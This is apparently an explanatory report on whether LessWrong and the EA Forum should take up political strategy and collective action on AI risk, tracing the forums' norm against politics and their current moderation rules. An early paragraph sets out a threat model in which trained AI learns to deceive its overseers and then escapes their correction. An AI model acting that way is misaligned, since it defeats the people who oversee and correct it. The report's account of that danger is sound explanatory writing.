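# Should online communities take up political strategy and collective action on AI risk?

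## What is the dispute, and which communities are having it?

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public discussion sites whose members helped create the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. For most of their history, both sites discouraged political talk, especially about party politics. Since 2023, their members have argued over whether this still makes sense. Some want the forums to plan how to win laws and treaties against the most dangerous AI development, and to recruit people to help. Others expect such work to make the forums worse places for careful argument, or think it belongs elsewhere.

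In this report, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Political strategy means working out how to bring about a law, a treaty or an election result, as distinct from judging whether it would do any good. Collective action means many people joining in something, such as a protest, that works only if enough of them take part.

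The fear of catastrophe starts from how developers build AI systems. They train an AI to produce outputs that score well rather than specifying its aims directly, so it may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with good scores. In a 2025 LessWrong thread, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one participant describes the usual next steps: human feedback sometimes rewards a deceptive answer because it looks like a good one, habits that helped with training tasks become lasting drives, and a capable system then finds that misleading its overseers serves those drives. If it also plans better than they do, they may be unable to correct it. The thread's opening post adds a route that doesn't require deception, in which institutions hand work to AI because it is cheaper and people gradually lose control of the economy and the state. Members disagree widely about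 the odds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers extinction extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier research, while another participant in the thread expects methods against deception to work and to remove most of the danger.

### The forums, their operators and their money

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 with essays on human reasoning from a blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The rationalist community consists of the people and groups that grew up around the site and the blogs linked to it. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, and a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which is led by Oliver Habryka and also runs a conference campus in Berkeley.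 Lightcone counted almost twice as many visitors to LessWrong in 2025 as in previous years.

Lightcone has political side projects. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that has had more than nine million views, and helped launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It also built the site for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party, but conceded that this was an odd job for it and that it should not do much similar work. Posting on LessWrong doesn't commit anyone to supporting these projects, though an outsider could easily assume it does.

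Lightcone's other site, the AI Alignment Forum, is for technical research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. It opened under that name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Membership is restricted. Only 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI and their collaborators, could post directly as of about 2021, according to the site's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which directs everyone else to start on LessWrong.

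Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its main forum, the EA Forum, covers AI safety alongside global poverty and animal welfare, and is run by a nonprofit, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the departing head of CEA's online team estimated that a little over 1.5 full-time staff now work on the site, down from about five before the 2025 cuts. Toby Tremlett has taken over the forum and its moderators. The departing head also wrote that drama brings in the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections, and no longer trusts the community to correct itself. This small staff would have to moderate any political arguments the forum allowed.

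PauseAI is an activist network whose central meeting place is a Discord chat server. It wants an agreed or legally required pause in the development of more capable AI. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. An international body runs the website and the volunteer teams, while national groups set their own strategy. PauseAI gives each new volunteer a one-to-one call, which nobody at LessWrong does, and asks them to act with a local group, start one or join a team.

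Even so, the communities' memberships overlap. In a reply to *Our current big stupid*, a 2024 LessWrong post about preparing for wide public support, a PauseAI volunteer described the server as a mix of alignment researchers, movement organisers, experienced protesters, artists, developers and ordinary people from around the world. PauseAI's kind of work has been rare among the field's institutions. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 EA Forum post, says its author knew of almost no major AI safety organisation that had done any coalition-building or activism.

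The forums share funders with one another and with the research groups. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which has directed over a billion dollars from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving had given CEA more than $34.7 million by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry. Lightcone received $2.96 million over two years under Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023), most of it for LessWrong. Moskovitz's foundation later stopped giving in that area. Lightcone now depends on private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone warned that it would probably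 shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

In the summer of 2026 the company also began brokering grants. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a platform on which funders can follow the recommendations of chosen evaluators. In the provisional list for the first round, Tallinn would give $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz would give about $5 million. The evaluators included Soares, LessWrong's founder Yudkowsky, and Habryka, who heads the company that runs the site. A political stand that appeared to come from LessWrong would therefore also affect the reputations of many other institutions.

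### Five activities under one name

Members disagree even about how political LessWrong already is. The 2025 thread on governance opened with the complaint that the site barely discusses the subject. One participant responded with a spreadsheet of posts tagged AI, judging 34% clearly relevant to governance and another 12% possibly relevant. Another went by the titles on the same list and put the share at 12 to 15%. The first participant counted any post with a bearing on policy, while the second counted only posts that seemed to be about policy itself.

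At least five activities go by the name of "politics" in this debate, and they ask quite different things of a reader.

- Discussing policy is asking what a rule would do: whether a licence for large training runs, for instance, would catch the dangerous ones.
- Discussing strategy in public is asking how to get that rule passed, whom to approach and what to concede, on a page that opponents can read too.
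- Raising money for candidates asks readers to pay for an election result. In the United States it may also cost them something later, since a donation can count against a person who wants to work in government.
- Organising protests or letters asks for their time, or for their names in public.
- A forum speaks with one voice when its operators use the site itself to take a position, including on behalf of members who reject it.

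LessWrong has long been much more comfortable discussing policy than political strategy. *Our current big stupid* complained that almost every post on AI analysed the AIs and almost none discussed how governments with public backing could stop people from building dangerous ones. A commenter agreed that members happily discuss idealised policies ("spherical policies in a vacuum") but find actual politics forbidding.

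Eric Neyman, a former alignment researcher who now looks for giving opportunities in policy and advocacy, shows how much one person's views can differ across the five. In October 2025, Neyman used *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on LessWrong, to urge readers to donate to Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, two state legislators running for Congress who have both written AI safety bills. Neyman gave Wiener $7,000, the legal maximum. Earlier that year, Neyman had objected when LessWrong redesigned its front page around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neyman thought it was good for people to read the book, but that the site's value lay in being neutral ground for rigorous discussion and that the display looked like an official endorsement of one thesis.

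Habryka replied that LessWrong promotes strongly argued work all the time without adopting its conclusions, and would do the same for an equally good book on the other side. Habryka's colleagues were less certain. One attributed the promotion mostly to the site's usual practice of featuring good writing, but gave a 5 to 20% chance that the team put in extra effort because it agreed with the message. Another, who had worked on the banner, thought the promotion used up some of the site's standing, but that the subject was important enough to justify it. Neyman accepts policy discussion and goes as far as fundraising, but does not want the forum to have a view.

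### Why the question became pressing

Until 2023 the choice was mostly hypothetical. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* recalls that before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, hardly anyone outside the field expected general AI soon, so no politician could have been expected to care. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky was still deeply pessimistic about policy work in early 2023, then changed course and began giving podcast interviews. PauseAI held its first protest that May. In November the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and PauseAI demonstrated outside. By the end of 2024 MIRI, which had been a technical research group for most of its existence, had shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public.

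Opinion among the field's leaders moved the same way. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, cites a survey taken that February at the Summit on Existential Security, in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. *Best practices already exist*, posted on the Alignment Forum, also makes the argument, calling the present moment a test of whether computer scientists who want to do good will leave more comfortable work for advocacy.

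Events then moved faster than the discussion. AI company employees published an open letter in July 2026. By the autumn, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been hacked, and Jacob Coxon had resigned with a post that went viral. A legal group has sued OpenAI over the hack. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves recursively, according to an observer quoted in thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room with basic questions.

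The newsletter also reports a survey by the Democratic data analyst David Shor, in which 64% of US voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime, even after its importance had risen as much in a week as in the whole year before. So most voters are worried, but few are likely to choose a candidate on that basis. People who want laws soon have to decide whether to wait for AI to rise in the ranking or to help raise it and, if they help, where to do it.

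### The positions

Four answers recur. The most restrictive is that the forums should stick to ideas and keep out politics, including campaigns, parties and tactics. A looser one is that members may argue about whether a political action would have good results, but may not use the forum to press one another into joining it.

Others would organise elsewhere. Some want a separate site for AI policy because people who work in policy seem reluctant to comment on LessWrong. Some want to involve people outside the existing membership. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. In practice, forums and campaigns can overlap. In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, posted on the EA Forum, Hutchinson (2026) told effective altruists that they were neglecting politics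 and described meeting a member of Parliament in a campaign that PauseAI's British branch had organised.

The last answer is to organise within these communities. Kuperman (April 2026) told LessWrong's readers in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that ambitious regulation would never pass without an electoral movement behind it, and directed them to a website promoting Moskovitz for president. One reader was confused about whom Kuperman was arguing against, since LessWrong had already carried posts supporting Bores, Wiener and Moskovitz, and others on lobbying. Kuperman replied that the target was an attitude on the forum that politics is too hard to model and pointless to engage in. That attitude predates LessWrong.

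## How did rationalist forums come to avoid politics?

Members who want to keep politics off LessWrong usually quote the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". It is the title of an essay Yudkowsky published on the blog he shared with Hanson. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2011), gives the essay's date as 18 February 2007. Many people know the slogan but haven't read the essay, in which Yudkowsky asked for much less than a ban on politics.

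### What Yudkowsky advised

Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) begins by arguing that politics was a matter of life and death for our distant ancestors, because the side a person took in an argument could get them or a rival killed. It also affected sex, wealth, allies and reputation. Yudkowsky argued that people still have the instincts this produced, and that these take over when they argue about the minimum wage. He called this history obvious and gave no evidence for it. His practical advice does not depend on it, however. The advice only requires that people reason worse about politics than about other things, which experiments can test.

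The essay's best-known phrase, "arguments are soldiers", describes how people reason badly once they know which side they are on. They feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, and conceding a point feels like stabbing an ally in the back. Yudkowsky thought this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their professional work. If so, it is particularly damaging to a discussion group, because members who can't criticise an argument for their own side can't get rid of the bad ones.

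Yudkowsky's example is a standard puzzle from AI research about conflicting rules: if all Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, was Nixon a pacifist? Almost any other subject would have worked, but this one distracts readers with party politics and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. Yudkowsky guessed that whoever wrote it couldn't resist a dig at the other side.

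In the essay, Yudkowsky advised anyone making a point about science or reasoning to avoid examples from contemporary politics where possible. If the point is itself political, they can use Louis XVI and the French Revolution. But he also wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". Someone writing about a campaign to ban evolution from schools should go ahead, he added, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are responsible.

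One sentence does give the stricter reading some support. Yudkowsky called politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, but a terrible one in which to learn or discuss rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". No group meets that condition, so the sentence, taken literally, is close to a ban. By 2011 the forum's own summary also leaned toward the stricter reading. In the repost, its advice begins "If you must talk about politics", a grudging phrase that is missing from the original.

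### From advice to taboo

When LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky formally banned two topics until the end of April 2009, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named*. They were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might one day take events out of human control. The singularity had crowded out other subjects on the old blog, and Yudkowsky wanted a site about human reasoning to establish itself first. The norm against politics, by contrast, grew up informally, with no stated purpose or end date.

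By January 2012, members were arguing about the gap between the essay and the norm. In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012), thomblake argued that Yudkowsky had meant to discourage needless political examples, and that members, thomblake included, had stretched this into a rule against political speech. thomblake thought a post that was actually about politics and relevant to rationality should not be downvoted for being political, and proposed a special thread for other political discussion.

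Several replies accepted the history and defended the taboo anyway. One person agreed that the essay was only personal advice but fully endorsed the norm that had developed from it, describing it as a scale of rising penalties on which respected members got more leeway. This person also opposed a separate politics thread, because readers would learn there who was a "Blue" and who a "Green", the forum's stand-ins for rival parties, and would let that affect their votes on those people's comments everywhere else. Another commenter worried that a Green newcomer who saw a thread full of Blues would leave, and that after some years the membership really would lean Blue and stop challenging bad Blue ideas. Members in Melbourne had tried discussing politics at their meetings, and a large fraction judged the results significantly negative.

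Critics of the taboo complained mostly about its breadth. One wrote that a vocal part of the forum treated democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and even the purpose of juries as off limits, which made some real problems very hard to discuss. Another feared that politics would get worse if calm people kept treating it as low-status and hopeless and left it to everyone else. The same commenter still thought the risks of a politics thread on LessWrong outweighed the benefits, and suggested a separate site. In a poll on whether to have such a thread, about 20 people voted for it and 20 against.

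Members went ahead with political discussion in the summer of 2012. In reply to *Is Politics the Mindkiller? An Inconclusive Test* (2012), one member told a story about a mayor who won't let a man tear down a fence until the man finds out why it was built. The same member had mostly given up political discussion about a year earlier, said their life was noticeably better, and suggested that others test how long they could go without it. The *Politics discussion thread* of August 2012 had rules meant to keep people from defending arguments out of loyalty to a side. Each comment was to make a single argument, voters were to reward any argument that answered the one before it, even if a good rebuttal existed, and people were to discuss issues rather than parties.

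The thread covered income inequality, public healthcare, abortion and the sentence given to the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik. At least one participant mocked Mitt Romney's presidential campaign while admitting that the rules discouraged it. Another observed that when Greens offer Blues tactical advice, it always amounts to giving up at least half of the Blue positions. Participants judged that nothing terrible had happened, and the host of a follow-up thread thought the experiment had gone well enough to repeat every month. But these people had chosen to take part. A commenter in the August thread pointed out that a poll posted late in a politics discussion mostly reaches people who like politics and didn't think the discussion was a failure.

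### Neoreaction, downvotes and "hard mode"

LessWrong acquired a political reputation despite the norm. Neoreaction is a right-wing, anti-democratic movement that grew out of the writings of Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. He had commented on Yudkowsky and Hanson's blog before LessWrong split off from it. When a member asked in 2012 why Moldbug was so popular on LessWrong, Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't. In that year's survey, 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5%) identified with the movement. Outsiders still associated the site with neoreaction. *Reliable Sources: The Story of David Gerard* (2024), a critical profile of a Wikipedia editor, accuses Gerard of deliberately creating an association between rationalists and neoreactionaries, starting from a passing sentence on the website TechCrunch. A reader on the EA Forum replied that the profile understated the real link.

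Some members suspected that the norm of avoiding politics had helped fringe views. They reasoned that anarchists, libertarians and neoreactionaries had no chance of winning elections, so their ideas could be treated as theory, while positions held by a major party counted as politics. Others doubted this, because neoreactionaries' views on race met with heated reactions. The survey can't show who was right, because a few prolific posters can strongly influence a site's discussions even when almost everyone there disagrees with them.

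In October 2013 another member tried to shift responsibility from writers to readers. This member agreed that writers should still avoid gratuitous digs, but said readers had begun to use "politics!" as an excuse to attack factual statements that made them uncomfortable. The member cited the response to a post which had argued that denying global warming was a better test of irrationality than believing in God. The post stood at −2 and had at one point fallen to about −7, while a reply that complained of its vagueness and appealed to the norm against politics stood at +44. Yet the median respondent to the 2012 survey had put the probability of human-caused warming at 90%. The member's explanation was that many members were libertarians who accepted the science but disliked hearing their political allies called irrational.

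The votes are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. One commenter thought people were instead objecting to tying the site's name to an ideological issue, and that any single belief is a poor test of rationality, which is about how people change their beliefs. The member's conclusion is harder to dismiss. The rest of society will keep turning factual questions into partisan ones, so people who want to think clearly about them have to control their own reactions. If a forum drops every subject that political parties take up, the parties decide what it can discuss.

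In July 2014 LessWrong had to deal with members using votes to fight each other. An investigation found that one user had downvoted more than half of another's comments, hundreds in all, and was by far the heaviest downvoter of several other members who had complained. Some said this had distressed them or discouraged them from using the site. When a volunteer moderator demanded an explanation, the user described it as weeding out people who weren't rational enough. The moderator banned the user permanently, but banned accounts could still vote until programmers changed the software later that month, and the user kept coming back under new names.

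The case is weak evidence for or against the norm. The user cited the quality of the comments, but other members, including Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the motive was political. If Alexander was right, discouraging political talk had not removed the factions, and they could still hurt each other without writing anything.

Alexander made that remark in an argument over whether to replace the slogan. In *Politics is hard mode* (2014), Rob Bensinger proposed "hard mode", a term from video games. He argued that it would make the difficulty a matter of degree, invite people to ask "hard for whom?", and sound less like an insult. Bensinger quoted Miri Mogilevsky, who had mostly heard the old phrase used condescendingly and had a better opinion of it after reading the essay. Mogilevsky asked whether it was "politics" for a woman to describe what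 it was like to attend meetings made up mostly of men. Mogilevsky also argued that since nobody is perfectly rational, people who are trying to be have nobody better to discuss politics with than one another.

Yudkowsky answered that local community matters were exempt, and that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been a more precise term for the essay's subject. Bensinger didn't think this solved the problem, because factions form over local matters too. People also tend to see the status quo as neutral and only the objections to it as political, which makes any ban hard to apply fairly.

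Bensinger was not trying to get people to talk about politics more, but Alexander feared that the new phrase would have that effect because people enjoy proving themselves in hard mode. Alexander argued that people notice when they fail at a video game, but can fail at political reasoning and spend their whole lives believing that everybody else is wrong. If LessWrong relaxed its taboo, Alexander wrote, "we are doomed". Slate Star Codex's traffic for 2014 also showed how strongly the subject attracts readers. The typical post on politics had somewhat over 3,000 views, one on race and gender had 8,000, and one with the tag "things i will regret writing" had 16,000, about five times as many as a post on rationality.

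Bensinger saw no risk that LessWrong would fall in love with politics and worried more that it would look arrogant. Alexander's figures show that controversy can crowd out other subjects, which is a good reason to limit it on a site with another purpose, but they don't show that people reasoned worse after reading the controversial posts.

### The Culture War thread

A reader of Slate Star Codex set up a discussion board for the blog on Reddit. Arguments about Trump, gender and race began to take over, so the moderators confined them to a single thread. Alexander recounted in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) that the rest of the board then went back to subjects such as cognitive science and medicine. The thread grew to thousands of comments a week and became a separate community with its own norms.

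Alexander thought the discussion was often very good, though he admitted that he rarely read it. Six volunteers moderated the board, and participants praised the thread as a rare place where opponents tried to understand each other. In a survey of Alexander's readers, 51% of thread participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Most of those on the right were libertarians or neoreactionaries, with few ordinary conservatives, and only about 14% of all participants viewed Trump at all favourably. About 7% identified as alt-right, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. The survey can show that the thread was politically mixed but not that it was rational, and the praise came from its regulars. Still, the thread is the best evidence from these years that people close to the rationalist community could sustain political argument without constant abuse.

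Outside pressure ended the thread. Critics called it a gathering of neo-Nazis, then extended the label to the board, the blog's readers and finally Alexander, who is Jewish and mostly votes Democrat. People posted his real name, which the blog did not use, and urged friends to break off contact with him. One person offered money for discrediting information, and another phoned the clinic where he worked, pretending to be a patient, to try to get him fired. He kept his job and the blog survived, but he had a nervous breakdown and avoided everyone for a couple of weeks. He attributed some of the hostility to his own writing rather than the thread.

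Alexander thought better moderation would not have helped. Moderators can easily remove spam, slurs and abuse, but that still leaves people arguing politely for opinions that the public finds appalling. Even if these make up only 1% of the comments, enemies can make them 100% of what anyone hears about the site. Alexander had also come to think that the blog could contribute to work on AI, effective charity and the reform of science, and that a harassment campaign would make this harder. Some attackers had threatened to use his reputation against the causes he cared about.

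Around October 2018 he asked the moderators to move the thread elsewhere. One moderator taught at a college and feared that the connection would threaten that job. Others opposed the move, arguing that most comments were inoffensive and that giving in would reward the harassers. The vote was 5 to 4 for removal, and the thread closed early in 2019. Its supporters started a new board, r/TheMotte, where the main thread had 4,243 comments within a week.

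Yudkowsky's essay warned of a different danger, that politics would spoil the participants' thinking. Alexander suffered for hosting a discussion that he thought had mostly gone well. Keeping politics separate protected the board's other conversations but not his reputation.

### Judged by association

In December 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, asked the forum to reconsider. Members had learned to raise political matters by describing a general pattern and leaving out the case that had prompted it. In *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* (2019), Dai argued that this made their reasoning worse. Finding the right general description of a problem is hard, and a group can't help with it or catch mistakes if it never sees the problem. People usually bring up such a pattern because they feel strongly about the case behind it, and they tend to choose a description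 that supports their side, which nobody else can notice if the case stays hidden. The discussion then stalls as one side defends a poor abstract argument for a view that it holds for other reasons and that may even be right.

Dai's example was a 2009 quarrel in which some members found comments on the site offensive and others couldn't see why. Three veteran members had proposed general explanations of the disagreement before Dai attempted one, and all four could work from the same comments. Dai suggested relaxing the norm against discussing politics, but restoring it if things went badly. As another safeguard, the site might show political posts only to logged-in members with enough karma, the score users earn from votes.

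Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. Hubinger wanted to discuss AI safety on LessWrong without seeming to endorse a lot of unrelated political content, and expected people to make that association, accurate or not, if the site carried much political discussion. Another member had already stopped mentioning LessWrong in everyday life because political baggage from several years earlier gave hostile readers too much material for attacks.

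Dai conceded that this was probably a dealbreaker for many people, "maybe even me", but argued that efforts to prevent human extinction are inherently political and were bound to conflict with other people's politics as they grew. Dai asked how that could end well if the people involved still understood little about how politics worked. Hubinger suggested learning about it in person. Hubinger thought that moving technical AI research offline would slow it considerably, but that discussion of politics would lose nothing, because online political argument turns into attempts to win. Dai doubted that private conversation could spread an understanding of politics widely enough, and pointed out that much of the progress in the 2009 quarrel had come online.

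They also disagreed about how that quarrel had affected AI safety. Hubinger guessed that it had tainted the field. Dai thought it had been bad in the short run but had probably prevented later trouble by teaching members how people give and take offence. Neither had a way to measure the effect. The harassment Alexander had described in February of that year gives some support to Hubinger's worry, but it arose from arguments about race and gender, so it is weaker evidence about debates on, say, how to pass an AI bill. Another commenter objected that no fixed line separates political subjects from other subjects. Astronomy was political in Rome in 1632, the commenter argued, and a community whose habits of discussion would have failed there could hardly expect those habits to be adequate for making advanced AI safe.

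The following month, however, the moderators set limits on election posts. On 29 January 2020, with a US presidential election due that November, one of them posted a *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* (2020). Members could still write about the election on their personal blogs within the site, but moderators might hide those posts from the front page, the list of recent discussion and the list of all posts. The moderator acknowledged that Yudkowsky's essay had "turned into a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests", and gave three reasons for keeping the norm.

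The first reason was that political examples make it harder for people to agree on the right general ideas, which is nearly the reverse of Dai's argument. The second was that politics attracts the wrong newcomers. People who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics may do no harm while they discuss rationality, but when they discuss politics with one another they attract people who split 60 to 40, who in turn attract people still more interested in politics. The third was that politics drives away the right people, because it bores them, endangers their reputations or exposes them to attack. The last two reasons concern who joins and who leaves rather than the quality of reasoning, so they would apply even to a forum whose members argued about politics perfectly.

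The moderator borrowed a comparison of election politics to a swarm of locusts, which a community can't defeat but can keep out of some areas until it passes. One reader asked for links to earlier surges of election talk and couldn't find many, and another remembered only occasional cases. A member of the site's team recalled that in 2016, before LessWrong had personal blogs, there had been "basically just a ban". Someone else remembered no firm ban, had found election talk in the archives, and thought that members had followed an unwritten rule. The team member said that the aim was not to stop all political talk, because long-standing members could discuss politics productively where fewer people would see it.

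People who were there disagreed about whether the forum had banned politics in 2016, so it is hard to credit a ban with keeping it quiet that year. One commenter wanted better evidence this time and asked the moderators for a public list of the posts they hid. The list would help show whether LessWrong had fended off an influx of political posts or whether most of them had gone elsewhere.

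## What rules do the forums apply to political posts now?

LessWrong and the EA Forum both allow political posts, but moderators control how visible they are by sorting posts into two categories, frontpage and personal blog. All visitors see frontpage posts by default. Anyone with the link can read a personal blog post, but most visitors won't see it unless they change a setting or look for it.

### How placement works on LessWrong

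LessWrong's moderators put a post on the frontpage if it is broadly relevant to the site's main interests, is timeless (not about recent events) and tries to explain rather than persuade. Everything else goes on personal blogs, including divisive subjects and discussion of the community itself. According to *Renaming “Frontpage”*, a moderator's post about the site's design, the team promotes posts that don't try to "build social momentum" and avoid hot-button issues likely to start runaway arguments.

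Placement makes a large difference to a post's reach. Readers can still find a personal post by ticking a box on the homepage, opening the list of all posts or visiting the author's profile. They can also subscribe to an author, as the *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* suggested in 2020. Comments on personal posts normally appear in the homepage's feed of recent discussion, but moderators sometimes hide them when an argument becomes particularly controversial, political or unproductive. Only frontpage posts can be "curated". Moderators curate about three posts a week that they consider especially good and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically over half of the subscribers open the email.

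In return, authors need only 50 karma to moderate comments on their own personal posts, compared with 2,000 on the frontpage, so someone fairly new to the site could run a campaign from a personal blog and still moderate the discussion.

The team deletes spam and criminal material. It also reserves the right, "to a very limited degree", to delete posts that seriously threaten the site's long-term values, mission and culture. When a member asked what that meant, someone on the team said such cases would be extremely rare, and later added that the team could usually "unlist" a post instead, so people with the link could keep discussing it.

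One LessWrong moderator described the frontpage as the material the team is comfortable with as a person's first experience of the site. Moderators do not mean it to be a list of what matters most. Another defender of the system wanted to stop mainstream political movements from co-opting the site, and applied the same reasoning to announcements by AI safety organisations. This person thought that comments by staff at MIRI or Lightcone already seemed to gain momentum because of who wrote them, and that putting their organisations' news on the frontpage would make that worse.

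All this assumes that readers know personal posts exist, and many did not. *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, restated Yudkowsky's original advice under a title that would be harder to misremember. In the comments, a moderator admitted that even long-standing members hadn't realised how much they were missing, and one reader wrote, "ooh, there's a 'show personal blogposts' button?" The moderator considered making the button more obvious, or replacing the default ban with a penalty of 50 karma, so that a personal post with 75 or more would appear to everyone.

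The same comments contain the best-documented case of moderators breaking their own rule. In May 2020 they largely stopped putting posts about Covid on the frontpage, because readers had complained that it was hard to talk about anything else. From December they made an exception for weekly updates by Zvi Mowshowitz, who now writes the AI newsletter. Habryka wanted readers to have basic guidance at the most dangerous stage of the pandemic. But the updates were openly political. In one, Mowshowitz called for abolishing the World Health Organization, and in another he described New York's mayor as the "second-worst person".

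A member objected that calmer posts about Covid stayed off the frontpage while "gold-star club members" could rant there, and that LessWrong appeared to be endorsing Mowshowitz's demands. The moderators mostly conceded the facts. One said that Mowshowitz's updates clearly violated the guidelines even after he had toned them down, and that the episode was strong evidence that the site needed a system less dependent on judgment. Anyone who thinks AI is now a similar emergency could request the same exception, but would face the same objection.

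### Timeless, or not political?

Moderators have also disagreed about which political posts, if any, belong on the frontpage. When one of them put a post touching on current politics there, Raemon moved it back to the author's personal blog and explained that the team was divided. Habryka and Ruby leaned towards allowing political subjects as long as the treatment was timeless. Raemon saw some appeal in that rule but thought that in practice "avoid politics" was too important to give up. He also pointed out that, under the published guidelines, people were still supposed to avoid political topics, and he wanted the team to announce any change before acting on it.

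To pass Habryka's test, the author would have to explain why the question will still matter in ten years, while Raemon's would require drawing readers' attention away from the conflict, however lasting the question is. An essay on whether democracies can regulate a technology that their richest companies are racing to build might easily pass Habryka's test and fail Raemon's. In this case the team didn't have to choose between the tests, because Habryka didn't think the post was very timeless. Raemon thought that putting it on the frontpage had already done some damage, because newcomers had found it and made the comments worse.

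In early 2026 Habryka wrote that LessWrong had discouraged content about US politics for many years under his management, but had stopped about four or five years earlier, as politics became more relevant to what many members were trying to do. The team still kept such content off the frontpage "unless it tries pretty hard to keep things timeless and non-partisan", which combines the two tests. His account also suggests that the team's attitude to political posts changed more than their placement did, because Raemon had already endorsed a system in January 2021 under which members could discuss politics but not on the frontpage.

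Habryka was answering a reader who thought that someone who runs the site shouldn't reveal in his comments which party he prefers. Like the member who had worried in 2012 about Green newcomers, the reader feared that supporters of one party would gradually leave. Habryka shared the worry but thought it would be worse for administrators to hide their opinions than to state them and try hard to be fair. A rule that depends on what moderators consider partisan gives readers a reason to want to know the moderators' politics.

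Not everyone has noticed the change. In one discussion, a member apologised for not knowing that LessWrong allowed politics. Another replied that cheering for Republicans or Democrats was still taboo, but that the blanket ban had ended years earlier and posts about AI legislation, including campaigns for particular bills, were allowed. Someone else commented drily that the site would find it a little tricky to reverse its position after nearly two decades of calling politics the mind-killer.

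### Evaluation and rallying

Raemon has since proposed a different distinction, based on how a post tries to affect its readers. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025), a post about how to build a political bloc without ruining the rationalist community's thinking, Raemon wrote that LessWrong is for evaluation and at best "a very specific kind of rallying". Evaluation means arguing about whether an action would have good results, while rallying means pressing people to join it.

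Under this test, a post may argue that a candidate or project will have good or bad consequences, or examine what people on LessWrong feel able to say. Raemon borrowed an example of the right approach from John Wentworth, another member, who suggested that people ask what incentives they would create by blaming a particular person, instead of asking whom to blame. Unlike asking whom to blame, which starts a fight over status, the question about incentives can have an answer.

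Raemon was wary of posts that try to change what people can acceptably think or say on LessWrong, and gave two examples. One was a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other declared that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. Hardly anyone on the site would defend fraud, so Raemon can't have been objecting to that post's conclusion. Both posts invite readers to stand with the writer, and make anyone who hesitates look bad. Raemon was also wary of shaming people without an argument, setting traps that make it hard to argue back, and trying to create a false impression of consensus.

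Commenters objected to part of this. One said there has to be a way to propose new norms. Another, who often wrote posts to widen what people felt comfortable saying on LessWrong, had nearly called the rule blatantly wrong. Raemon agreed that the wording was too strong, and said that giving reasons for a norm was "extremely fine" and that doing so in emotional language was fine in some contexts. Raemon mainly opposed using shame to imply that anyone who disagreed was a bad person.

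Members can still publish rallying posts, but these won't reach the frontpage or be eligible for curation, and moderators who think one is bad for the culture "might yell at you". Raemon, the moderator who gave this interpretation, suggested that rallying might need another forum or tool. He was speaking only for himself and had not shown his post to the rest of the Lightcone team, but his interpretation fits the official preference for explaining over persuading.

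People usually defend such a division by saying that places like LessWrong are scarce. One member argued that people turn almost every communication channel into a contest over who will side with whom, so a forum where they mostly say what they think is true is worth protecting, even if some kinds of coordination have to happen elsewhere. Another replied that a community ought to be able to coordinate while still saying only what it believes. Raemon's test leaves some room for that. A request for donations can pass if it comes with an honest estimate of what the money would do, and Raemon himself had given to Bores's campaign. Such a request would probably still not make the frontpage, because elections aren't timeless.

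### The EA Forum's policy

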